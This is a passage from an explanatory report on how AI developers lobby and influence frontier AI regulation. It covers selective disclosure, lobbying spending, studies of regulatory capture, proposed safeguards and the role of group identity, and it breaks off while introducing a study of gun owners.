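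Developers can mislead officials without lying by choosing what to reveal. For example, a company might pay for outside audits of four models at $2 million each. If three audits found nothing and the fourth found a flaw that could have helped somebody attack a power grid, the company could truthfully tell a committee that audits cost millions and that most of them find nothing. A legislator who also knew about the flaw might think the audits were well worth the $8 million.

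Officials can partly protect themselves. If they know that the company keeps audit reports, they can ask for them and treat a refusal as a bad sign. They can also ask a rival company or a safety organisation. But they cannot draw conclusions from the company's silence about a report they don't know exists. Incident reports and published safety plans also affect later lobbying, because officials learn from them what to ask about.

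Lobbyists for AI companies often describe their visits to congressional offices as education. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that academics told the Associated Press this gives the lobbyists an edge over impartial policy groups. The information they provide can still be accurate and useful. For example, a developer may know that a reporting deadline is too short for anyone to work out what went wrong, which would matter to a legislator who wants good reports.

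### Subsidy

Lobbyists mostly visit legislators who are already their allies. If lobbying were mainly persuasion, they would spend most of their time with undecided legislators, whose minds they have the best chance of changing. *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, by the Substack writer cainhillier, describes Hall and Deardorff's 2006 explanation that lobbying is a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist.

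Suppose a legislator supports a light-touch AI bill, but her two aides have other work and can spare only ten hours for it this month. A lobbyist gives them draft text, a technical briefing and answers to likely objections, which would have taken them another thirty hours to prepare. Her office can now do forty hours' worth of work on the bill in ten. The lobbyist has made her far more active on the bill without buying her vote or changing her mind.

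She also has little reason to check the material, because she trusts the lobbyist's aims and checking would use up the time the lobbyist saved her. The lobbyist's wording can therefore end up in a bill. In a frontier AI rule, that wording might be the definition of a large developer or of a reportable incident.

Safety organisations can also subsidise their allies, as the sponsors of California's SB 53 could. Money helps either side hire people who can draft a bill, but a subsidy does little unless a legislator wants it. According to cainhillier, a group's total budget therefore matters less than how many members of Congress will accept its technical material without checking it.

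Lobbyists' preference for allies suggests that lobbying doesn't work simply by changing legislators' minds, but it could still involve exchange. Donors may reward legislators who already agree with them, and an ally may need a lobbyist's information to persuade undecided colleagues.

### The race to learn before the industry grows

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and the industry developing a new technology. People often discover a technology's harms only by using it widely, so policymakers learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, and by the time policymakers know which rule would be best, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

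Regulating immediately would avoid the delay, but policymakers would have to guess at the right rule. If laboratory tests could reveal the harms in advance, Callander thinks regulators should wait for the results before letting the industry expand. But he expects such tests to reveal only part of what matters, particularly about effects on society.

He argues that an industry's political power doesn't grow in step with its sales. It depends on how many votes the industry can deliver, directly or indirectly, and he names four sources:

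- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry or in the businesses that supply it and buy from it.
- **Message:** how sympathetic the public is to the industry.
- **Money:** what it can spend.
- **Coverage:** whether its voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count.

Frontier developers could make up for their small numbers if many other businesses came to depend on their models, because a strict rule would then also threaten jobs at those businesses.

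Callander also expects companies that enter the market early to use their political power against later rivals by lobbying for standards that favour their own technical approach. An established developer may therefore want a strict rule if it can meet the rule more easily than its competitors can. Newcomers have a reason to copy the established approach so that nobody can use the rules against them.

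Callander proposes two ways to slow the growth of the industry's power. Congress could put an independent agency in charge of regulating AI. Such an agency is harder to pressure because changing its powers may need a supermajority in the Senate, and a new one would have no existing ties to the industry. Failing that, Congress could choose one existing agency in advance, so that companies and activists couldn't seek out whichever agency favored them. Callander acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency, so he says Congress should think carefully about who staffs it.

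He also proposes that policymakers shape the industry by keeping the companies with the most money separate from those that employ many people and have a popular message. Competing companies might then also oppose each other in politics and reveal what they know about the technology.

Research by Callander and Li, which he cites, casts some doubt on that last hope. They found that it becomes harder to get information about harms from companies as market competition increases, because the companies still hope to profit from AI. Competition might therefore divide the industry's lobbying without making companies more honest about harms.

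Callander describes his account of how the race will develop as speculation, and he does not test it. The account gives a reason to act early, but it does not prove that a weak early rule will be easy to strengthen later. A company that has adapted to the first rule may oppose a stricter one just as strongly.

### How much lobbying there is

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Both work for Public Citizen, which wants stricter AI rules, but they used public records and explained their method.

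The count of AI lobbyists includes anyone whose disclosures to the House of Representatives mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once during the year, even if the rest of their work had nothing to do with AI. Nine out of ten of these lobbyists mentioned AI itself. The count misses people who used only vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres.

The total is a poor measure of how many people lobby on frontier AI rules in particular. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had 51 AI lobbyists, slightly more than Amazon. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91. Clients also included companies in health care, media and defence.

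The imbalance between companies and other groups is clearer. Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings. Unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centres rose from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025. Data centres could give AI companies the geographical coverage that Callander describes, since they bring construction work and tax revenue to places with no AI laboratory. They also annoy people who live nearby or fear higher electricity bills, so the industry may gain coverage but weaken its message.

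Spending reports show how much each developer spends on lobbying. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Three years later it was spending about forty times as much. The table shows federal lobbying spending in 2026, in millions of dollars. Its figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), two reviews by the political reform group Issue One (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

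| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, spent $2.15 million in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined third-quarter total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, up 61% in a year, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia used a definition from the tax code and the other two used the one in the lobbying law, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

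AI developers' lobbying spending has grown rapidly, but from almost nothing. The older technology companies still spend much more, though their spending is growing slowly. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) counts $41 million for 11 large companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier.

These figures cover lobbying on many topics, so they don't measure how much companies spent to loosen frontier AI rules. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Anthropic's topics in the third quarter included children's online safety, export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity, and that OpenAI's included copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models and safety oversight. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*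 (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the Financial Times that companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a topic on a disclosure form doesn't show whether the company supports or opposes a measure. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in every quarter in the table, and it has supported several bills that would add to developers' duties. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

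Lobbying budgets also differ from the contributions in Grossman and Helpman's model. The budgets pay for lobbyists' time and expertise, so they fit the information and subsidy accounts better. Election spending, which companies report separately, is closer to exchange.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

Most lobbying conversations leave no public transcript, but federal rule-making produces a written record. An agency that proposes a rule usually has to invite public comments and must consider them before it decides. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to test a theory called information capture, according to which well-funded companies gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information.

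One study collected comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten federal agencies. Removing very short comments, mass mailings and other unsuitable material left 2,664 comments. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared the model's results with hand-labelled comments.

Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, while a university or civil-society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more law and government material than individual companies, which may mean companies leave the formal legal argument to their trade associations.

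Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. That is a fair reading of the citations, but the theory is mainly about the advantage companies get from private knowledge, much of which citations miss. For example, a developer can describe an unpublished test result, or say that a proposed audit would take six months, without citing anything.

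The study also doesn't show which comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. But in a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, apparently to protect the rule against a legal challenge.

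### Why more money does not reliably win

*Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book by Baumgartner and colleagues, found little relationship between the resources spent on an issue and success, according to cainhillier. This is evidence against the idea that money simply buys outcomes.

Lobbying money can affect a rule even when spending and results are only weakly linked, because companies may spend most on the rules that are hardest to influence. In the worked example above, developers paid more than twice as much once a safety organisation opposed them, and got a stricter rule. The rule would have been even stricter without the extra money, but comparing only spending and results would suggest that the money had hurt them.

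Influence can also leave no spending to measure. Groll and O'Halloran model an agency that proposes a rule, knowing that the industry will lobby to weaken it. Fighting the lobby is a burden for the agency, and lobbying is costly for the industry. The final strictness is

x − β/2α,

where x is the rule the agency would like, β is the burden on the agency, and α is the industry's cost of lobbying.

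Suppose that x = 10 and α = 1. With a burden of 4, the agency proposes a rule of 16, expecting resistance, and the industry lobbies it down to 8. With a burden of 12, the agency proposes 8, and the industry needs half as much effort to lobby it down to 4. With a burden of 20, the agency proposes no regulation and the industry doesn't lobby. In this example, the industry does less visible lobbying as its influence grows.

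The side that defends existing policy has an advantage apart from its budget, because it needs to stop a bill at only one of the steps to becoming law. A federal bill may have to pass a subcommittee, a committee and a vote in the House, then a committee and a vote in the Senate, and then get the president's signature. If it had an independent 80% chance at each of those six steps, it would become law only about 26% of the time.

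The political scientist Christine Mahoney's interviews with American lobbyists fit this pattern. According to cainhillier, 81% of those who defended the status quo said they had at least some success, compared with 41% of those who wanted change. On narrow issues, 60% said they had fully achieved their goals, compared with 7% on issues that affected the whole political system. Lobbyists judged their own success, and the American part of the study covered only 65 cases, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

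These results suggest that developers can change a definition or a deadline more easily than they can defeat a popular bill. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so opponents of such a law have the advantage there. In a state that already has a law, its supporters defend the status quo. Developers who want Congress to override that law have to pass a bill, which safety organisations need to stop only once.

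## When influence becomes regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from the regulated industry's influence. Lobbying can loosen a rule without causing regulatory capture, for instance when a developer persuades legislators to extend a reporting deadline that is too short for useful reports. People who allege capture in AI policy disagree about what it looks like. Some say large developers want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and others say the industry wants weak rules or none.

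### From Stigler to a wider meaning

The economist George Stigler made the best-known case that industries control their own regulation. In a 1971 article, he argued that an industry usually acquires the rules that govern it, which are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, he built on Olson's point about small groups. Producers can organise to fund campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office, while consumers remain unorganised.

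The typical captured rule in this theory keeps competitors out. If a town's ten taxi companies persuade the council to stop issuing licences, each company can charge more because no new rival can undercut it.

*George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His claim also went further than later evidence supports. In the book they edited on preventing capture, Carpenter and Moss (2013) observe that people often blame capture when markets or regulations disappoint them. They conclude that there is no longer compelling evidence for the old view that powerful companies inevitably buy their regulators and always defeat the public interest.

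The economist Sam Peltzman kept more of Stigler's argument but noted that a rule can protect the public and still favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. American law makes drug companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank reforms in 2010 to make banks safer, but the cost of the reforms drove many smaller banks out of the market.

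Researchers now also use "capture" for rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count as capture rules that officials don't enforce, agencies that lack the money to act, and federal laws that displace better state ones. A missing rule can also count if industry influence explains its absence. They note that most people who write about AI still use the word in Stigler's sense.

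Writers disagree about whether bribes and promises of future jobs count as regulatory capture. *Regulatory Capture: Sources and Solutions*, a law journal article, treats them as corruption instead, while Wei and colleagues list both among the ways capture can happen.

### What would prove capture

Most people who allege capture make no serious attempt to show what caused the policy. Carpenter and Moss therefore proposed a stricter definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. Under it, regulation must "consistently or repeatedly" turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser has to show three things:

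- what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough for others to dispute
- that the policy departs from it in the industry's favour
- that the industry intended this departure and caused it.

The one-year delay in Illinois's frontier law shows why capture is hard to identify. Anthropic asked for the delay, but so did a state agency, and legislators might have agreed for the agency's sake alone. The safety group Secure AI also asked for it, which suggests that the delay may have served the public. A single delay also falls short of the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

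A close match between a rule and a company's wishes doesn't establish capture by itself either, as Carpenter argues in work that Tran and colleagues cite. They also review studies that compared large numbers of public comments with the final rules and found at best a weak link between what commenters requested and what agencies did.

The hardest part of identifying capture is often defining the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking to laws that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld if challenged. On this view, an agency is captured when special interests steer it away from the purpose of those laws. This test would work if California's attorney general repeatedly ignored developers who broke their own safety frameworks. It helps much less when companies lobby over the text of the law itself, as they have in most of the conflict over frontier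 AI.

Experts don't agree on what AI regulation should achieve. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but people also mentioned innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. A rule that serves one of these goals may damage another, so a critic can describe almost any compromise as capture by judging it against a goal it damages.

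A demanding standard of proof for capture will miss some real cases. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an agency that expects a hard fight may propose no rule, so there is no lobbying to find. Carpenter treats capture as a spectrum from weak to strong, so a researcher could find that an industry had captured one clause without concluding that it controlled the whole law.

The definition also covers only the regulated industry. A safety organisation or another industry can pull a rule away from the public interest too, and anyone blaming it for the result would first have to show the same three points.

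### What experts and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024, before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, but did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often, with counts from the paper's abstract.

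| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and goals and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings and speak at hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what to reveal and what to withhold |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
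| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists or pay for coverage |

Agenda-setting can happen long before anyone drafts a bill. Interviewees said that companies warned officials against regulation that might help China win an "AI arms race". Companies also published their own safety policies, which could become the starting point for a law. One interviewee complained that companies liked to move arguments into technical details, where outsiders were at a disadvantage.

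The counts show which channels experts considered important, not how much each changed policy. The interviewer also showed experts a list of channels before asking which mattered most, so some may have named channels they would not have thought of themselves. Experts in only four interviews identified donations and gifts as important at the time, and another expert expected them to become so. Companies and investors have since put far more money into elections, so that result is out of date.

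Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. Wei and colleagues also warn against claiming that capture has occurred. Their study is good evidence of how companies try to influence officials, often in private, but it can't show what the policy would have been without those efforts.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news reports. They listed 27 patterns, including lobbying, threats to withdraw investment, officials' shares in regulated companies and exaggerated claims about AI. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and found 249 cases of these patterns in total. The articles most often described attempts to shape public debate, or companies that ignored or misread laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. The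 most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

Of the 100 articles described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, 75 came from a search around four events: the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. All 75 were from Reuters. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, though the Edinburgh piece describes all 100 as coverage of the four events.

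Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles (about ten of 25) but only 3% of the Reuters articles (about two of 75). Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that news reports are a poor guide to lobbying because business often does best on issues that journalists don't cover.

The two readers of each article also had trouble agreeing on which patterns it showed. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They resolved their differences by reviewing the evidence together, and dropped cases on which they couldn't agree.

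Many of the 249 cases would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law, and a minister who repeats an industry argument may simply believe it. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether these patterns affected regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than a count of news reports can support.

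To establish whether lobbying weakened a bill, researchers would need evidence about how officials made their decisions. They could compare successive drafts with the changes that companies requested in private, and ask officials why they accepted any they did. They could also look for similar bills that companies did not lobby on. If legislators weakened those bills in the same way, lobbying would be a less convincing explanation.

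### Strict rules to shut out rivals, or weak rules for everyone

The charge that large developers want strict rules comes from Stigler's theory. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench its leading companies, because companies such as Google and Facebook will help shape the rules meant to restrain them. He prefers to leave most problems to general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which judges can apply to new technology case by case.

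Fixed costs can give large companies an advantage even if they never ask for one. An outside audit that costs $2 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. This advantage largely disappears if the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as the heavier duties in the three state laws do. The start-up would then pay nothing, and no covered company would pay more than 0.4% of its revenue.

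Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about the opposite outcome, in which industry influence leads to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to limit competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said AI developers had not yet built successful businesses worth protecting, which is no longer true of the largest ones. The other said regulatory costs could hardly keep anyone out of a market in which training a model costs a billion dollars. The second argument is better, though it doesn't apply to start-ups that adapt existing models.

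Companies also allege regulatory capture when it serves their interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some who make this charge are sincere, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes many AI rules. They also cite a study of Boston's taxi market, where claims that the industry had captured its regulator helped justify deregulation.

The economist Bruce Yandle used the story of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain why sincere and self-interested people support the same law. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it stops their legal competitors from selling that day. Politicians can please both groups with one law and defend it in public with the Baptists' arguments.

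Safety campaigners could be the Baptists of AI regulation and established developers the bootleggers, but the story fits the campaign for weaker rules equally well. Some people sincerely believe that regulation would hurt independent programmers or help China, and companies that would save money under weaker rules can fund campaigns based on those arguments. A bootlegger's support doesn't show that a law is bad. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales might still reduce drunkenness, and requiring proof that drugs work protects patients even when the requirement favours large drug companies.

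Safety arguments can weaken rules as well as strengthen them. Tran and colleagues summarise work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a company might say that only its own researchers know how to measure a dangerous ability, so the law should let it choose the test. California's SB 53 lets developers set their own risk thresholds. This is consistent with Yew and Judge's argument, but legislators may have chosen this approach because nobody had a better standard.

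The two accusations lead to different predictions about what a company will ask for and what will happen afterwards.

| Evidence | Company wants to shut out rivals | Company wants weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule should cover | Smaller companies and open-source developers as well | As few companies as possible, preferably not itself |
| What the rule should demand | Costly duties that the company already meets | Voluntary standards, or plans that it writes itself |
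| Private requests | Keep the duties and remove exemptions for rivals | Remove duties that it accepts in public |
| Results of the law | Fewer new competitors | Little change in how developers behave |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315. The law's heavier duties apply only to large developers, which is evidence against the idea that the two companies backed it to burden start-ups. They might still have wanted to burden each other or another large company. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

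A company that sincerely cares about safety could behave the same way, because it would already take the precautions it wants the law to require. Its response to a duty that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals is therefore better evidence of its motives. Its private requests to policymakers would also help, but they are hard to obtain. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

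### Whether a single regulator would be easier to capture

The choice of regulator also affects who can capture it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that regulators often defer to the companies they oversee, usually without corruption. But he notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and he worries more about other industries. Doctors, lawyers, universities, banks and media companies could lose business to AI, and a central AI regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow it down.

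Professional groups could ask for a rule that a licensed professional must check any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle conflicts over such rules openly, because the choices are political and a technical agency shouldn't make them. Callander favours an independent agency, but he is mainly concerned with pressure from the AI industry. Neither has tested whether his approach works for AI.

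Ball proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But a private body could attract more developers by setting weaker standards. Ball recognises this risk of a "race to the bottom" and says his proposal includes safeguards against it.

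His idea draws on Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which concedes that private regulators might help the companies that pay them to cheat on the government's goals. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, co-founded Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* argues that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and could compare what the regulators told it. This advantage nearly disappears for frontier AI, which has so few developers that the government could supervise them directly.

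### Proposed safeguards and how well they work

Officials with their own technical experts can check what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest more money for government research and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ball doubts that Congress would provide it, because the office that enforces American export controls on AI chips is short of money and modern computers even though both parties support its work. But he also says that the American and British AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able staff, so the government can hire experts when it tries.

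Who pays the experts also matters. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had helped fund technical jobs in government. One said that having more technical expertise made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may have prevented mistakes, favoured the industry, or done both.

Independent funding would help academics and auditors disagree with developers. One interviewee described asking a circle of researchers at an AI ethics conference, all critics of corporate influence, how many had had ties to the AI company DeepMind, and a large share had. Wei and colleagues recommend giving researchers funding from outside the industry and access to the computers and data they need. Philanthropic money can supply some of this, but wealthy donors also have views about AI, and researchers who depend on a donor may hesitate to disagree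 with them.

Disclosure rules require companies to report their lobbying and other contacts with officials. Tanglis and O'Grady used such reports to count AI lobbyists, but the reports don't show whether the lobbying changed anything. Most of the experts interviewed doubted that disclosure would be enough to limit influence. One disagreed and pointed to American laws on lobbying and foreign agents as examples of strict, effective rules.

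Proposals to limit regulatory capture include watchdogs, independent reviews of new rules, and public advocates, who are officials whose job is to argue for the public when an agency makes a decision. Advocates can make arguments that scattered consumers would not pay for, and they may be most useful before anyone has written a draft, when companies have the most room to define the problem. They would still have to decide which of the public's conflicting goals to defend. Wider consultation also takes time, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes quickly.

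These safeguards are less suited to what Wei and colleagues call cultural capture, in which officials favour people whose background, friends or status they value. Many interviewees thought no specific measure would reduce it much.

There is little evidence from other industries that the safeguards work. Wei and colleagues call their proposals preliminary. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules on contacts between officials and companies, an idea from tobacco control. But they concede that efforts to hold the tobacco, drug and oil industries to account have often fallen short.

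The more encouraging results they cite come from public campaigns. In 2021, campaigners helped persuade the American government to change its position on temporarily waiving trade rules that limited production of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. A review of climate activism found strong evidence that it can change public opinion and news coverage, and moderate evidence that it can affect voting and what politicians say.

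## Shared identity among AI developers

In-group identity is a person's sense of belonging to a group, which makes the group's standing part of their own. People therefore oppose rules that seem to insult their group. Models of lobbying usually leave out this motive and assume that a company opposes a rule because of its cost. An engineer who thinks of herself as a builder may take a bill on outside audits as a claim that builders can't be trusted, and fight it even if her employer already pays for audits.

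Identity could explain why some people campaign against rules that exempt them. The evidence is much stronger for American gun owners than for AI developers.

### How little it takes to form a group

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know what makes people favour their own group. According to Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, he planned to start with groups that meant almost nothing and add features until favouritism appeared, but it appeared before he had added any.

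Tajfel asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. He then told each of them privately which group they belonged to, supposedly based on their answers but really at random. Each participant then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups.

Some choices made participants trade their own group's total points against its lead over the other group. In Otten's example, a participant could give their own group 12 points and the other group 11, or give their own group 11 and the other 9. The second choice gives their own group one point less but doubles its lead. Participants cared a good deal about fairness, but they still favoured their own group, and in some cases they cared more about the lead than the total. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament noted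 that only a fairly irrelevant label separated the groups.

These results led to social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-respect from their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others. In *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe a review of four decades of experiments. The review found that favouritism grew when people believed they had chosen their group or when experimenters reminded them of loyalty or competition, while reminders about equality reduced it. A 2025 study of 20 countries found favouritism in all of them, though its size varied.

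The experiments are an imperfect guide to regulation, which mostly imposes burdens. Otten reports that labels reliably affect how people share out good things but not penalties, although Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe the findings on this as mixed. Critics have also suggested that participants favoured their own group because they expected its members to return the favour.

Developers have money at stake as well as a group to defend. In experiments where participants could pay themselves as well as others, participants kept the most for themselves and still favoured their own group when dividing the rest. This suggests that group identity adds to self-interest rather than replacing it.

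### Identity as a cost

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added identity to the standard economic account of what people want. They write a person's well-being as

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ),

where aⱼ is what person j does, a₋ⱼ is what everybody else does, and Iⱼ is her self-image. Self-image depends on which social categories she belongs to, how well she fits the ideal for each, and whether she and others follow its "prescriptions", the behaviour that people expect of its members.

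Suppose that builders are expected to release their work quickly and never ask permission. An engineer who sees herself as a builder then feels worse about herself if she supports a licensing law, even if the licence costs her nothing. She may also be upset when a colleague campaigns for the law, because in Akerlof and Kranton's model other people's actions also affect how she feels about herself. Akerlof and Kranton add that outsiders can change these feelings for their own purposes, as the makers of Marlboro cigarettes did with advertising.

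Identity can also overcome the free-riding that Olson described. Akerlof and Kranton point out that graduates donate to their old universities. A wish to protect the value of their degrees would not explain these gifts, because each graduate would then leave the giving to the rest. A start-up founder who is proud of standing up for founders likewise has a reason to write to her legislator, whether or not the letter will change the result.

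The earlier example of a single lobby shows how this could affect a rule. In that example, the public gained b from each step of strictness, developers paid s²/2 for a rule of strictness s, and the government gave public welfare a weight of a. Now suppose that each step also costs developers k in group standing. If the government leaves this loss out of public welfare, the rule becomes

s = (ab − k)/(a + 1).

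With a = 1, b = 10 and k = 2, the strictness of the rule falls from 5 to 4. The value of k is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it. If officials counted developers' hurt pride as part of public welfare, strictness would fall to 3.

Developers also spend more on weakening the rule than they save by doing so. Lowering its strictness from 5 to 4 takes another 5.5 in contributions but saves only 4.5 in compliance costs, so a company that cared only about profit would stop at 5. This overspending may be a sign of shared identity, although a company might also overspend to discourage legislators in other states.

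Safety campaigners can care about their group's standing too. In the earlier example, a safety organisation that lobbied for half the public's benefit raised the rule to 7.5. If its supporters also gained 2 in standing from each step while developers lost 2, the rule would stay at 7.5, but developers would pay about 45 instead of 28, and the safety organisation about 12 instead of 6.

### Sincere belief and tactical argument

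A developer who says that audits are useless may believe it or only find it convenient to say. Group membership can affect what the developer believes. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed experiments on people who wanted to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that they search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and that they feel objective because they don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

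Kunda argued, however, that people accept a conclusion they like only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. A developer who wants to believe that her company's models are safe can focus on the tests they passed. She will find it harder to keep believing this after one of the models breaks into another company's computers.

Psychologists in the 1970s objected that such results didn't require a motive, because people might be reasoning from what they already believed. An engineer who has seen many models launched without a disaster may doubt the danger because of that experience rather than loyalty. We can't tell which explanation is right from her opinion about regulation alone.

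Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people wanted to be accurate. Those who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes, but only if they knew about this requirement before they saw the evidence. Wanting to be accurate didn't remove every bias, especially when people knew no better way to reason.

Motivated advocacy includes both arguments that people believe because they suit their group and arguments that people use without believing them. The table shows some ways to tell the two kinds apart.

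| What to look at | Sincere belief shaped by the group | Tactical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Much the same as public ones | Different from public ones |
| After the person leaves the industry and sells their shares | The view persists, or fades slowly | The person soon drops it |
| Told before reading the evidence that they must defend their view to a neutral examiner | The reasoning becomes more balanced | The wording becomes more careful, but the position stays the same |

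These signs can mislead. Somebody who leaves a company may keep the same friends, and so the same reasons to agree with them. One organisation can also contain both kinds of advocate, such as a founder who sincerely fears regulation and a lobbyist who uses whichever of her arguments works best. The gap that Wei and colleagues reported between companies' public and private positions suggests that the companies choose their positions tactically, but it doesn't show what their engineers believe.

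Whether developers' opposition to a bill is sincere or tactical matters to a legislator who wants to reduce it. Good evidence, or a bill that doesn't treat developers as suspects, might persuade a sincere opponent, while a tactical opponent would want lower costs.

### Lacombe's study of gun owners

The best-studied example of identity in a fight over regulation is the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights organisation. According to Northwestern IPR's *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, the political scientist Matthew Lacombe read more than 900 issues of the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, from 1930 to 2008, including 422 editorials on gun control. He also collected more than 3,200 letters about guns from four newspapers over the same period.

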